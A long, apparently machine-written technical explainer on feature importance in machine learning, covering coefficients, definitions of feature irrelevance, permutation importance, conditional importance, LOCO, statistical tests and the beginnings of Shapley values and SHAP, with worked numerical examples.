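# Feature importance in machine learning: how the methods work, what they reveal about a trained model, and what they cannot show

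## What a feature importance score is and which questions it is asked to answer

Feature importance methods score each input, or feature, of a trained machine learning model by how much the model's output or accuracy depends on it. A feature can be an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. Analysts often turn to these methods first when a model is too complex to read. The methods compute different things, so the same feature can rank near the top under one and score zero under another even when both calculations are correct. Much of this disagreement arises because people use the word "importance" for several different questions.

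### What a model is, and why a large one cannot be read

A model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict an outcome from the features of one case. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the features of a house are its three bedrooms, two bathrooms and age of 15 years, and the outcome is its price of 345,000 dollars. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the actual outcome. Under squared error, a common choice of loss, a prediction that is off by 3 has a loss of 9.

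The rows come from a data distribution, which describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. For instance, houses with five bedrooms and one bathroom are rare. A trained model can make useful predictions for new rows from the same distribution, but its predictions for other rows may not be useful. Many importance scores depend on the distribution as well as the model, so the same house-price model can have different scores in two cities.

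Large language models are hard to understand even though researchers can read every one of their billions or even trillions of parameters and record how each internal component responds to a prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) reports that these numbers do not provide an explanation and are of little help in predicting the response to a new prompt. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab now has a team working to find out what the lab's own AI is doing.

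### From coefficients to importance scores

In a linear model, each feature has a parameter to itself:

f(x) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

The coefficient bⱼ is the change in the prediction when xⱼ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Using it as an importance score needs care because its size depends on the feature's units. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a formula for a car's horsepower in which top speed has the coefficient 2.466 and length has −13.13. Length has the larger coefficient in absolute value because the formula takes it in metres. In centimetres its coefficient would be −0.1313, and every prediction would be the same.

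The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature. The scikit-learn documentation page *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* does this for a model of the wages of 534 workers surveyed in 1985. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, but age, experience and education rank highest after the correction.

The coefficient of age in that model is negative, although older workers in the survey earn more, because the coefficient describes a change in age with everything else fixed. In the first five rows of the survey, experience exactly equals age minus years of education minus six. The data contain hardly any workers who could get a year older while their education and experience stayed the same, which is the change the coefficient describes.

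Reading importance from one coefficient per feature fails when a model includes interactions or curves. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *GLM, GAM and more* fits a model of daily bike rentals in which temperature interacts with the type of day. One extra degree adds 74.5 predicted rentals on a day off and 40.1 on a workday, when people ride to work anyway, so temperature no longer has a single coefficient. The relation between temperature and rentals is also curved, since going from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius should bring more riders out and going from 30 to 31 should keep some at home. A neural network can have interactions and curves among all its features, and typically none of its parameters belongs to a single feature. Getting one number per feature then requires calculating it from how the model behaves, and there are many ways to do so.

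A feature importance score measures how much a feature matters, but not the direction of its effect. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates feature importance from feature effects, which describe how the prediction changes with the feature's value. In a model of fuel consumption that Rousseeuw fits to 297 cars, weight contributes the largest spread to the predictions, followed by acceleration time. A ranking by size alone would not show that extra weight raises the predicted consumption and a longer acceleration time lowers it. The effect of temperature on bike rentals is positive in some cases and negative in others.

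A global score describes the model over a whole dataset, while a local score, also called an attribution, describes one prediction. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) illustrates the difference with models that estimate the gases in a planet's atmosphere from its spectrum. A global score can show, for example, that the carbon dioxide estimate depends most on wavelengths around 4.3 micrometres, so astronomers can check whether the model relies on a physically plausible part of the spectrum. A local score concerns the estimate from one observation.

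Lenders need local importance scores when a client asks for the reasons behind a decision. In a model that Rousseeuw fits to 1,000 German loan applications, the purpose of the loan has the largest effect overall. One applicant, a woman in her sixties who wanted a small, short loan for a television, had a predicted chance of success above 90%. Every term in her prediction was above average except the one for her high interest rate.

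### Four questions under one word

Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 731 days of bike rentals. She ranks its features in two ways, once by shuffling each feature's values and once by retraining the forest without the feature. Both rankings have temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data in the top six, but in different orders. She wants to know which feature really matters most, and the answer depends on what she means. Someone who calls education important in the wage model could be answering any of these questions:

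- Does the model's output depend on education? It does, since the coefficient is not zero and a different entry gives a different prediction.
- Does education carry information about wages? This is a question about the survey data, and it would have an answer even if nobody had trained a model.
- Would changing people's education in the world change their wages? A government that is considering subsidies for degrees needs to know this. scikit-learn's documentation warns that the coefficient may overstate the effect, because technically able people may both stay in school longer and earn more.
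- By what internal steps does the model use education? In a linear model the answer is one multiplication and one addition. In a large neural network it is a research problem.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats importance as inherently subjective and finds that researchers agree only that a feature's importance should at least be related to its predictive power. Even that requirement excludes much of current practice. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) separates methods that remove a feature to measure its predictiveness from methods that perturb the inputs and measure how much the output changes. Methods of the second kind do not require the true outcomes, so a feature can score highly on them and have no predictive power.

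### Five definitions of an irrelevant feature

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) start by defining what it would take for a feature not to matter at all, much as a statistical test starts with a null hypothesis. They arrive at several definitions that are not equivalent. In the formulas below, Xⱼ is the feature in question, X₋ⱼ is all the other features and Y is the outcome.

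**Functional.** The prediction never changes when only this feature changes:

f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for all x

Here g is some function that does not use the feature. The definition does not depend on the data distribution. Raskutti and colleagues add local versions, in which the condition needs to hold only near one input, or the slope is zero at that input. A feature can be irrelevant locally but relevant globally. For example, a model that outputs the larger of x₁ and 0 is flat around x₁ = −1 but rises with x₁ above 0.

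**Marginal.** The feature, taken alone, carries no information about the outcome:

I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which this definition and the functional one disagree. Let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, let the outcome be independent of both, and let the model be x₁ − x₂. The model predicts zero on every real row. But changing x₁ alone changes the prediction, so the model depends on a feature that has no bearing on the outcome. Researchers often describe this as a choice between being "true to the data" and "true to the model". *Regional Explanations* (2026) proposes a minimum requirement that respects both, which is that a local score should be zero for a feature that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on features that do.

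**Conditional.** The feature adds no information once all the other features are known:

I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) = 0

A doctor might ask which biomarkers are associated with a disease, which is a marginal question, or whether a given biomarker needs to be measured when all the others are known, which is a conditional one. A feature can be important in one sense and not the other. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 when they land differently, knowing either coin alone leaves the chance that Y is 1 at one half, so each is marginally irrelevant. Once one coin is known, however, the other determines Y. Conversely, if Y equals X₁ and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, then X₂ is informative by itself but redundant once X₁ is known. Neither definition is right in general. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends marginal importance for screening variables and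 for judging how well a cheap measurement predicts by itself.

**Risk-based.** The best achievable accuracy is the same without the feature:

R*₋ⱼ = R*

R* is the lowest expected loss that any model in a chosen class can reach with all the features, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest without feature j. Whether a feature is risk-irrelevant depends on the class, as an example from Raskutti and colleagues shows. Let X₁ be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let both X₂ and Y equal X₁². X₁ determines X₂, so X₂ is conditionally irrelevant. But a linear model needs X₂ to predict Y perfectly, because the best straight line in X₁ alone is flat. Risk-irrelevance also depends on the loss. Under squared error, a feature that changes the spread of the outcome but never its mean is risk-irrelevant, although it carries information. The risk-based and conditional definitions agree when the class is rich enough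 to contain the true distribution of outcomes and the expected loss is smallest only for that distribution.

**Causal.** Setting the feature to a different value from outside does not change the distribution of the outcome:

P(Y | do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = b)) for all a and b

The "do" means that someone sets the feature to the value a, rather than just observing that it has that value. Suppose the dose of a drug determines its concentration in the blood, and the concentration alone determines recovery. Changing the dose changes recovery, so the dose is causally relevant. But it is conditionally irrelevant for a model that already has the concentration as a feature, because it adds no information. It is at least as common for a feature to be informative without being causally relevant. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does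 not cause one. If experimenters assign the feature's values at random, the marginal and causal definitions coincide, which is why randomized trials can answer causal questions. Most datasets used to train models do not come from such trials.

These distinctions also apply to fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that several competing standards of fairness amount to different definitions of irrelevance for a protected attribute such as sex. Demographic parity is a marginal condition that requires the model's predictions to be independent of the attribute, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute leave the predictions unchanged. A lender who deletes the column for sex makes it functionally irrelevant, but may be no closer to demographic parity, because other columns may still carry much of the same information.

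The functional definition addresses whether a model's output depends on a feature. The marginal, conditional and risk-based definitions address three versions of the question about information, and the causal definition addresses changes in the world. None of the five addresses the model's internal steps, because two networks can compute the same function by entirely different steps and all five definitions would treat them alike. Raskutti and colleagues do suggest extending their framework to a model's internal components, which could establish whether a component matters but not what it does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar distinction. They define attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into a contribution per feature, and reserve "interpretability" for how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its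 structure.

### The two-feature example

A case small enough to work out by hand is useful for comparing scores. Let the outcome be

Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + ε

Both features are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0, independent of both. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. In both versions, training has succeeded perfectly, and the model is f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂. The remaining error is noise that no model could predict from these features.

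The formula is the same in both versions, so a score that depends only on the formula and the input must be the same in both. If a score changes when the correlation changes, it also measures something about the data. The correlation restricts which rows occur, too. At a correlation of 0.9, a row with x₁ = 2 typically has x₂ near 1.8, and a row with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 1.8 almost never occurs, though the model will still return a prediction for it.

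Both features are relevant in both versions under the functional, marginal and conditional definitions, so methods that target these definitions can disagree only about how important a feature is. The causal question remains open because the equation, read as a description of the data, does not show whether X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₁, or something unmeasured influences both. The effect of intervening on X₁ depends on which of these is true.

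## Measuring the loss of accuracy when a feature is shuffled or left out

An analyst can measure how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature by removing that feature's information and recording how much the average loss rises. Permutation importance does this by shuffling the feature's values among the rows. Conditional importance replaces each value with one that is plausible given the row's other features, and leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) retrains the model without the feature. All three methods need the true outcomes to calculate the loss.

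### Permutation importance

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the model's average loss on rows that it did not see in training.
2. Shuffle one feature's column among those rows, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Compute the average loss again with the same model, and subtract the first loss from the second.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the differences, since each shuffle gives a slightly different result.
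5. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

In a formula, where L is the loss and X̃ⱼ is a value taken at random from feature j's column:

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* page gives the same calculation for measures such as accuracy, where higher is better, so it subtracts the shuffled result from the original one. The shuffled column has the same mean and spread as before. Only its connection to the outcome and to the other columns is gone.

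Ewald and colleagues warn against using the training rows in step 1. An overfitted model has partly memorised those rows, so shuffling a column of pure noise can raise its loss.

Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. Breiman used these "out-of-bag" rows as held-out data. He shuffled one feature in them, took the trees' most common prediction for each row, and compared the error rate with the rate before shuffling. In one dataset, the forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that vote alone had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

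In Breiman's diabetes data, the second feature had by far the highest score, followed by the eighth and the sixth. A forest with only the second feature had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all the features. Adding the eighth lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked sixth instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that the eighth feature carries some of the same information as the second. If two features are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error, even though an analyst could delete either one without losing accuracy.

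In the two-feature example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ has a loss equal to the noise variance before shuffling. Replacing X₁ with its shuffled value X̃₁ makes the error 2(X₁ − X̃₁) + ε. X₁ and X̃₁ are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has variance 2, and the loss rises by 2² × 2 = 8. For X₂ the rise is 1² × 2 = 2. The score for X₁ is four times as large, although its coefficient is only twice as large, because the loss squares the errors. The correlation between the features doesn't affect the scores, because X̃₁ is independent of X₂ even when X₁ is strongly correlated with it. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature.

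### Scores from a tree's splits

Software for decision trees usually offers another importance score that requires no shuffling. A decision tree sorts rows through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is below 12 degrees. Training chooses each question to make the outcomes within the two groups as uniform as possible. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome, where p is the share of "yes" outcomes. It is 0.5 for an evenly mixed group and 0 for a uniform one. The split-based importance of a feature is the sum of the falls in impurity from splits on that feature, with more weight given to splits of larger groups. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, attribute this score's popularity to its simplicity and speed.

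Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested Gini importance on simulated data in which no feature was related to the outcome, so a sensible score would treat all the features alike. Each dataset had 120 rows, one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 simulations, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories, because they offer more possible splits. Two categories can be divided into two groups in only one way, but 20 categories can be divided in 524,287 ways, and the best of so many splits will fit some noise.

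In the same simulations, permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five features. But it varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so a single analysis could still give that feature a score well above or below the others. Overfitting can also distort split-based scores, because they come from the training data. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature with no predictive value can score high if the model can use it to overfit.

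One remedy is a forest that chooses its splits with statistical tests and trains each tree on rows drawn without replacement, which gave Strobl and colleagues reliable results. Another, from Nembrini and colleagues, corrects the Gini score itself and adds almost no computing time.

### Conditional importance: replacing a value with one that fits the row

In a follow-up, *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) found two reasons why permutation scores in forests favour correlated features. Trees tend to select these features as they grow, and shuffling then raises their scores further because it breaks their link to the other features as well as to the outcome. Conditional importance keeps the link to the other features by drawing X̃ⱼ from the distribution of Xⱼ among rows with the same values of all the other features. The formula is otherwise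 the same as for permutation importance.

At a correlation of 0.9 in the two-feature example, the values of X₁ among rows with a given x₂ follow a normal distribution with mean 0.9x₂ and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The original value and its replacement are two independent draws from this distribution, so their difference has variance 0.38. The loss rises by 4 × 0.38 = 1.52 for X₁ and by 0.38 for X₂. At a correlation of 0, x₂ provides no information about X₁, so the replacements are equivalent to shuffled values and the scores are 8 and 2 again. The model is the same in both cases, but the scores are lower at 0.9 because each feature contains most of the information in the other.

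Relative importance falls between permutation importance and conditional importance. The analyst chooses a set G of other features and replaces the feature being tested with values drawn to be consistent with only the features in G. The result equals permutation importance when G is empty and conditional importance when G contains all the other features. A doctor could use relative importance to check whether a few cheap blood tests make an expensive one unnecessary.

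In practice nobody knows the distribution from which the replacements should come, so it has to be estimated. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, present a package for the programming language R that offers several ways of doing so, and the package's manual by Burk, in *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations*, explains how they work:

- The Gaussian method assumes that all the features jointly follow a normal distribution, as in the two-feature example. It is very fast but cannot handle categories, and it may produce impossible values, such as a negative age.
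- The nearest-neighbour method finds the rows most similar in the other features (five by default) and copies the value from one of them at random.
- The tree method trains a decision tree to predict the feature from the other features, then copies a value from a training row that ends up in the same final group.
- Adversarial random forests model the joint distribution of all the features. They can mix numbers and categories but take more time and memory.
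- Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, built without using the outcome, that preserve the relations among the features.

Another approach is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the others cannot predict. The analyst predicts Xⱼ from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce values outside the observed range. Their version first uses ranks to convert each feature to a normal distribution, shuffles the errors on that scale, and converts the results back, so that no replacement value falls outside the observed range.

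A poor estimate of the distribution changes the score. Burk and colleagues compared their package with another one on bike rental data, using the Gaussian method in both. The packages gave different conditional scores for the year and for whether a day was a working day. These features are categories coded as numbers, which the Gaussian method fits poorly.

Even with a good sampler, a conditional score needs its own interpretation. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict bike rentals from temperature, apparent temperature and humidity. Temperature and apparent temperature have a correlation of 0.992.

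| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 729 | 285 |
| Apparent temperature | 689 | 266 |
| Humidity | 578 | 597 |

The scores are increases in mean absolute error. Humidity has by far the highest conditional score but ranks third in the other column. The two temperature readings have low conditional scores because each adds little to the other, so these scores don't show that temperature matters less than humidity in driving rentals.

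Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) argue in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* that whether the higher permutation scores of correlated features are a bias depends on the purpose. These scores are a poor guide to the coefficients of the process that generated the data. But in a search for disease genes, correlated markers can help to locate the relevant variant, and a method that lowers the scores of all of them may hide it.

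### LOCO: training again without the feature

LOCO compares the original model with a second one, f₋ⱼ, which the same learning algorithm produces from the data without feature j:

LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Leaving a feature out and retraining requires no replacement values, but it does require a new training run for every feature. The retrained model can also compensate by relying more on the remaining features. In the two-feature example at a correlation of 0.9, the best model without X₁ is 2.8x₂, because the coefficient of X₂ rises from 1 to 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8. The error of this model is 2(X₁ − 0.9X₂) + ε, so the loss rises by 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. Leaving out X₂ raises it by 0.19. At a correlation of 0, the remaining feature cannot compensate for the missing one, so the scores are 4 for X₁ and 1 for X₂.

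| Method | X₁ and X₂ at correlation 0 | X₁ and X₂ at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Conditional importance | 8 and 2 | 1.52 and 0.38 |
| LOCO | 4 and 1 | 0.76 and 0.19 |

LOCO is exactly half of conditional importance here. The retrained model in effect replaces the missing X₁ with its best guess, 0.9x₂. Conditional importance uses a random draw around that guess, which adds as much variance again. Hooker and Mentch prove that the factor of two holds approximately for any linear model fitted by least squares whose features depend on one another linearly. Analysts should therefore not compare a LOCO score from one study with a conditional score from another, although the factor does not affect which feature matters more.

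Two correlated features can both have low LOCO scores even when removing both would greatly increase the loss. With a correlation of 0.9, leaving out X₁ and X₂ together raises the loss by the whole variance of 2X₁ + X₂, which is 8.6, while their separate scores add up to only 0.95. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling correlated features jointly and then retraining, and xplainfi can score any user-defined group of features.

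A variant of LOCO shuffles the column instead of removing it, then trains a new model on the shuffled data. The new model has as many columns as the old one, so the two are easier to compare. On hourly bike rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked as important for a random forest under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant under this variant. An analyst who used the permutation ranking to pick a short list of features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly losing accuracy.

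### Rows that could not exist

Shuffling one column at a time produces combinations of values that never occur, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, two examples from Borgonovo and colleagues. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a dataset with sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes men pregnant as often as women. The permutation score then partly reflects the model's predictions for pregnant men, who were absent from the training data.

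This does no harm in the two-feature example because the model has the true formula, which is right even for rows that never occur. Real models have to extrapolate to such rows, and flexible ones do it badly. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five each had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A linear model ranked all ten features correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

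A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depended only on x₁, while x₂ had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there were data, the forest's predictions varied with x₁ alone. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows that fall in the same final group. Rows with a high x₁ and a low x₂ were rare in training, so the nearest training rows to such a row had either both values high or both values low. Some trees used one kind and some the other, so the prediction came to depend on x₂ as well, and x₂ received a positive score. A hundred neural networks trained on such data agreed well where there were data, but their predictions varied widely elsewhere, which also raised the score.

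Unrealistic rows created by shuffling can greatly inflate a feature's score. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to house values in Boston. It predicted well on test data, accounting for about 92% of the variance in the outcome (an R² of 0.92). The feature ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, had the highest permutation score, with shuffling raising the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so a model that always predicted the average would have a squared error of about 84. A rise of 220 can come only from absurd predictions for unrealistic rows. When they shuffled only the unpredictable part of ZN, on the normal scale, the score fell to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

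Their second remedy, which uses knockoffs on the same normal scale, left ZN with a score of 54. In theory, the two remedies estimate the same quantity if the features follow a normal distribution after the conversion. The gap between 0.72 and 54 suggests that the Boston data do not meet this condition well and is a reason to try more than one sampler before trusting a conditional score.

Shuffling can also give a high score to a feature unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove this with the earlier example of the model x₁ − x₂, where X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and neither is related to the outcome. If all three variables have variance 1, the model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction and has a loss of 1. Shuffling X₁ into X̃₁ stops the two terms from cancelling, so the error becomes Y − X̃₁ + X₂ and the loss rises to 3. Permutation importance is therefore 2.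 Conditional importance is 0, because X₂ determines X₁ and resampling X₁ given X₂ leaves it unchanged. LOCO is also 0 if the retrained model is the best possible one, because it also predicts 0.

The score of 2 is correct as a description of the model and wrong only as evidence about the outcome.

### Features that matter only jointly

A similar conflict arises without any correlation between the features in the exclusive-or example, where Y is 1 when two fair coins land differently. A perfect model has a loss of 0. Shuffling either coin makes the model wrong half the time, so each coin has a permutation importance of 0.5 under squared error. Conditional importance is also 0.5, since the coins are independent. Without one of the coins, the best prediction is always one half, so the LOCO score is 0.25. The reverse of LOCO, leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI), gives each coin a score of 0 because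 a model trained on one coin does no better than a constant prediction.

Shuffling both coins at once also raises the loss by 0.5, although their separate scores add up to 1. As Molnar and colleagues note, a feature's permutation importance includes all of its interactions with other features, so the coins' interaction is counted in full in both scores. Under LOCO, the separate scores of correlated features add up to far less than their joint effect. SAGE, a method based on Shapley values, divides the joint effect on the loss among the features so that their scores add up to the total.

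### What zero and non-zero scores imply

Ewald and colleagues worked out what an analyst may conclude about the data from each score. Many of their results require a model with the lowest possible expected loss. Conclusions from a score of zero also require the loss to be cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Squared error is not enough, because a model can minimize expected squared error and still ignore a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome.

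| Score | If it is not zero | If it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The feature is associated with the outcome, if it is independent of the other features among rows with the same outcome | The feature is independent of the outcome, if the model is optimal under cross-entropy and the feature is independent of the others, both overall and among rows with the same outcome |
| LOCI | The feature is associated with the outcome, if the models are optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | The feature is independent of the outcome, if the models are optimal under cross-entropy |
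| Conditional importance | The feature adds information to all the others | The feature adds none, if the model is optimal under cross-entropy |
| LOCO | The feature adds information to all the others, if both models are optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | The feature adds none, if both models are optimal under cross-entropy |
| Relative importance, given G | The feature adds information to G, if it is independent of the features outside G among rows with the same G and outcome | The feature adds none to G, if the model is optimal under cross-entropy and the feature is independent of those outside G, both among rows with the same G and among rows with the same G and outcome |

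The coin example shows why permutation importance has its odd condition. The two coins are independent overall, but among rows with the same outcome, each coin determines the other. Both therefore have positive scores, even though neither is associated with the outcome on its own.

Conditional importance needs the fewest assumptions. Even if the model is poor, a non-zero score is evidence that the feature provides extra information. However, this holds for exact replacement values, and an analyst can only estimate them. The conditions for LOCO are also idealized, since nobody can be certain that a model is optimal.

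These results mostly explain why the data scientist's two rankings of bike rental features disagreed. Her permutation scores came from a forest that can use season, month, temperature and date together, and these features overlap. A feature can rank high there because the forest uses it, even if another column could replace it. LOCO measures only what a feature adds to the remaining columns. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features at the top of the LOCO ranking, including season, temperature, wind speed and day of the week, do add information about rentals. The top features in the permutation ranking may mainly share information with others, or may not be associated with rentals at all. The conclusion about the LOCO ranking assumes that her forests are close to optimal. Their R² of 0.90 on test data makes this plausible but does not prove it.

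To test the theory where the truth is known, the same authors simulated 10,000 rows with five features. X₁, X₃ and X₅ were independent. X₂ was almost an exact copy of X₁, and X₄ was a noisier copy of X₃. The outcome was

Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ + noise

X₃, X₄ and X₅ are therefore associated with the outcome, while X₁ and X₂ are unrelated to it. The trained models, a linear model with interactions and a random forest, both had an R² above 0.99 on test data.

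LOCI correctly identified X₃, X₄ and X₅. Permutation importance identified X₄ and X₅ but missed X₃, presumably because the models relied on X₄ instead. In the linear model, it also gave positive scores to X₁ and X₂, because training had left the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ in the formula. The two parts cancel on real rows, but shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, as in the example with the exact copy. An R² above 0.99 did not rule out this problem, because test rows have the same correlations as training rows.

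Conditional importance and LOCO singled out X₅, which the paper treats as the only feature that adds information beyond the others. X₄ also adds some, because its own noise affects Y and is absent from X₃. But under the true formula, X₄'s conditional importance would be only about 1% of X₅'s. The simulation therefore also shows that a feature that directly affects the outcome can have almost no conditional importance when the data include a close copy of it.

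### Confidence intervals and tests

An importance score is an estimate that depends on the random shuffles, on which rows are in the test set and on which rows the model was trained on. More shuffles reduce only the uncertainty that comes from shuffling. How to deal with the other two sources depends on what the score should describe, and Burk and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. An auditor of a model already in use needs a score for that one fixed model. Someone comparing learning algorithms needs the average score over the models that an algorithm would produce from different samples. A scientist usually wants the score for the best possible prediction function, and in practice has to train the strongest model available as a substitute.

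For the average over models, the usual procedure is to split the data at random several times, train and score a model on each split, and see how much the scores vary. An ordinary t-test would treat these scores as independent. They are not, because the training sets overlap, and so the resulting intervals are too narrow. xplainfi offers a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which calculates the standard error as

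SE = √((1/m + n_test/n_train) · s²)

Here m is the number of splits, s² is the variance of the scores across them, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of rows in the test and training sets. The uncorrected formula has only 1/m in the brackets. With 15 splits that each put two thirds of the rows in the training set, the correction makes the standard error 2.9 times as large. The second term does not depend on m, so adding splits cannot shrink the interval to zero. According to Burk and colleagues, the corrected intervals contain the true value more often than the uncorrected ones, but still less often than they should.

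The conditional predictive impact test evaluates one fixed model. It replaces the feature with its knockoff in every test row, records how much each row's loss changes, and tests whether the average change is above zero. Burk notes that the test is guaranteed to be valid only with a single split into training and test data.

Another method, PIMP, shuffles the outcome instead of a feature. The analyst retrains the model on many shuffled versions of the outcome and collects the importance scores for each feature, which show how high its score can get by chance. The feature's real score has to be unusually high compared with these to count as evidence that the feature matters.

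The worked examples in *xplainfi* show that the choice of score matters more than the choice of test. The data have 5,000 rows, and the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect of its own, and x₄ is unrelated to everything. With boosted trees, the permutation importance of x₂, measured as a fall in R², was 0.0011, with a corrected 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The interval correctly excludes zero because the models do use x₂ a little, but this is not evidence that x₂ adds anything to x₁. The conditional test, applied to a random forest, gave p-values of 0.11 for x₂ and 0.40 for x₄, and very strong evidence for x₁ and x₃.

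With a random forest, LOCO gave the useless x₄ a score of only 0.004 but a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³, even after correcting for testing four features. The test compares two particular forests, and with so many test rows it can detect a tiny difference between them, even one unrelated to x₄'s usefulness. One possible cause is that a random forest considers a random subset of the features at each split, and the default size of that subset depends on the number of columns. Deleting a column of noise can therefore make the forest slightly worse. The variant that shuffles a column before retraining avoids this problem because it leaves the number of columns unchanged.

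Testing many features produces false positives even when each test is sound. Among 100 irrelevant features, about five will appear important in tests at the 5% level. For studies that aim to confirm a finding, Burk and colleagues recommend the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. For exploration, they consider it enough to limit the expected share of false positives among the selected features, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does. In xplainfi, both procedures adjust only the p-values, so a feature can fail the corrected test while its confidence interval still excludes zero.

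## Dividing a prediction among the features with Shapley values

Shapley values divide a total among the features, so the shares always add up to that total. The total can be one prediction, as in the widely used method SHAP, or a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, as in SAGE. Permutation and LOCO scores for single features, by contrast, need not add up to the features' joint effect.

### Players, coalitions and shares

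The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this division in 1953 for cooperative games, in which several players earn a payoff together. A coalition is any subset S of the players, and v(S) is the payoff that these players would earn without the others. To find the shares, imagine that the players join one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

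φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player j. There are d players in total and |S| players in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before player j. With three players, this probability is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one other player, and 1/3 when S contains both.

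This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of all the players together, minus the payoff of the empty coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

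The proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, starts with a game whose payoff is 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the payoff, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so each must get an equal share of the payoff. Any game is a weighted sum of games like this one, so additivity determines every player's share in it.

### SHAP: the prediction as the payoff

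*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into general use for explaining single predictions. In SHAP, the players are the features of one row x, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. This value is the average prediction, used as the baseline, for the empty coalition and f(x) for the full one. Efficiency therefore becomes completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the baseline.

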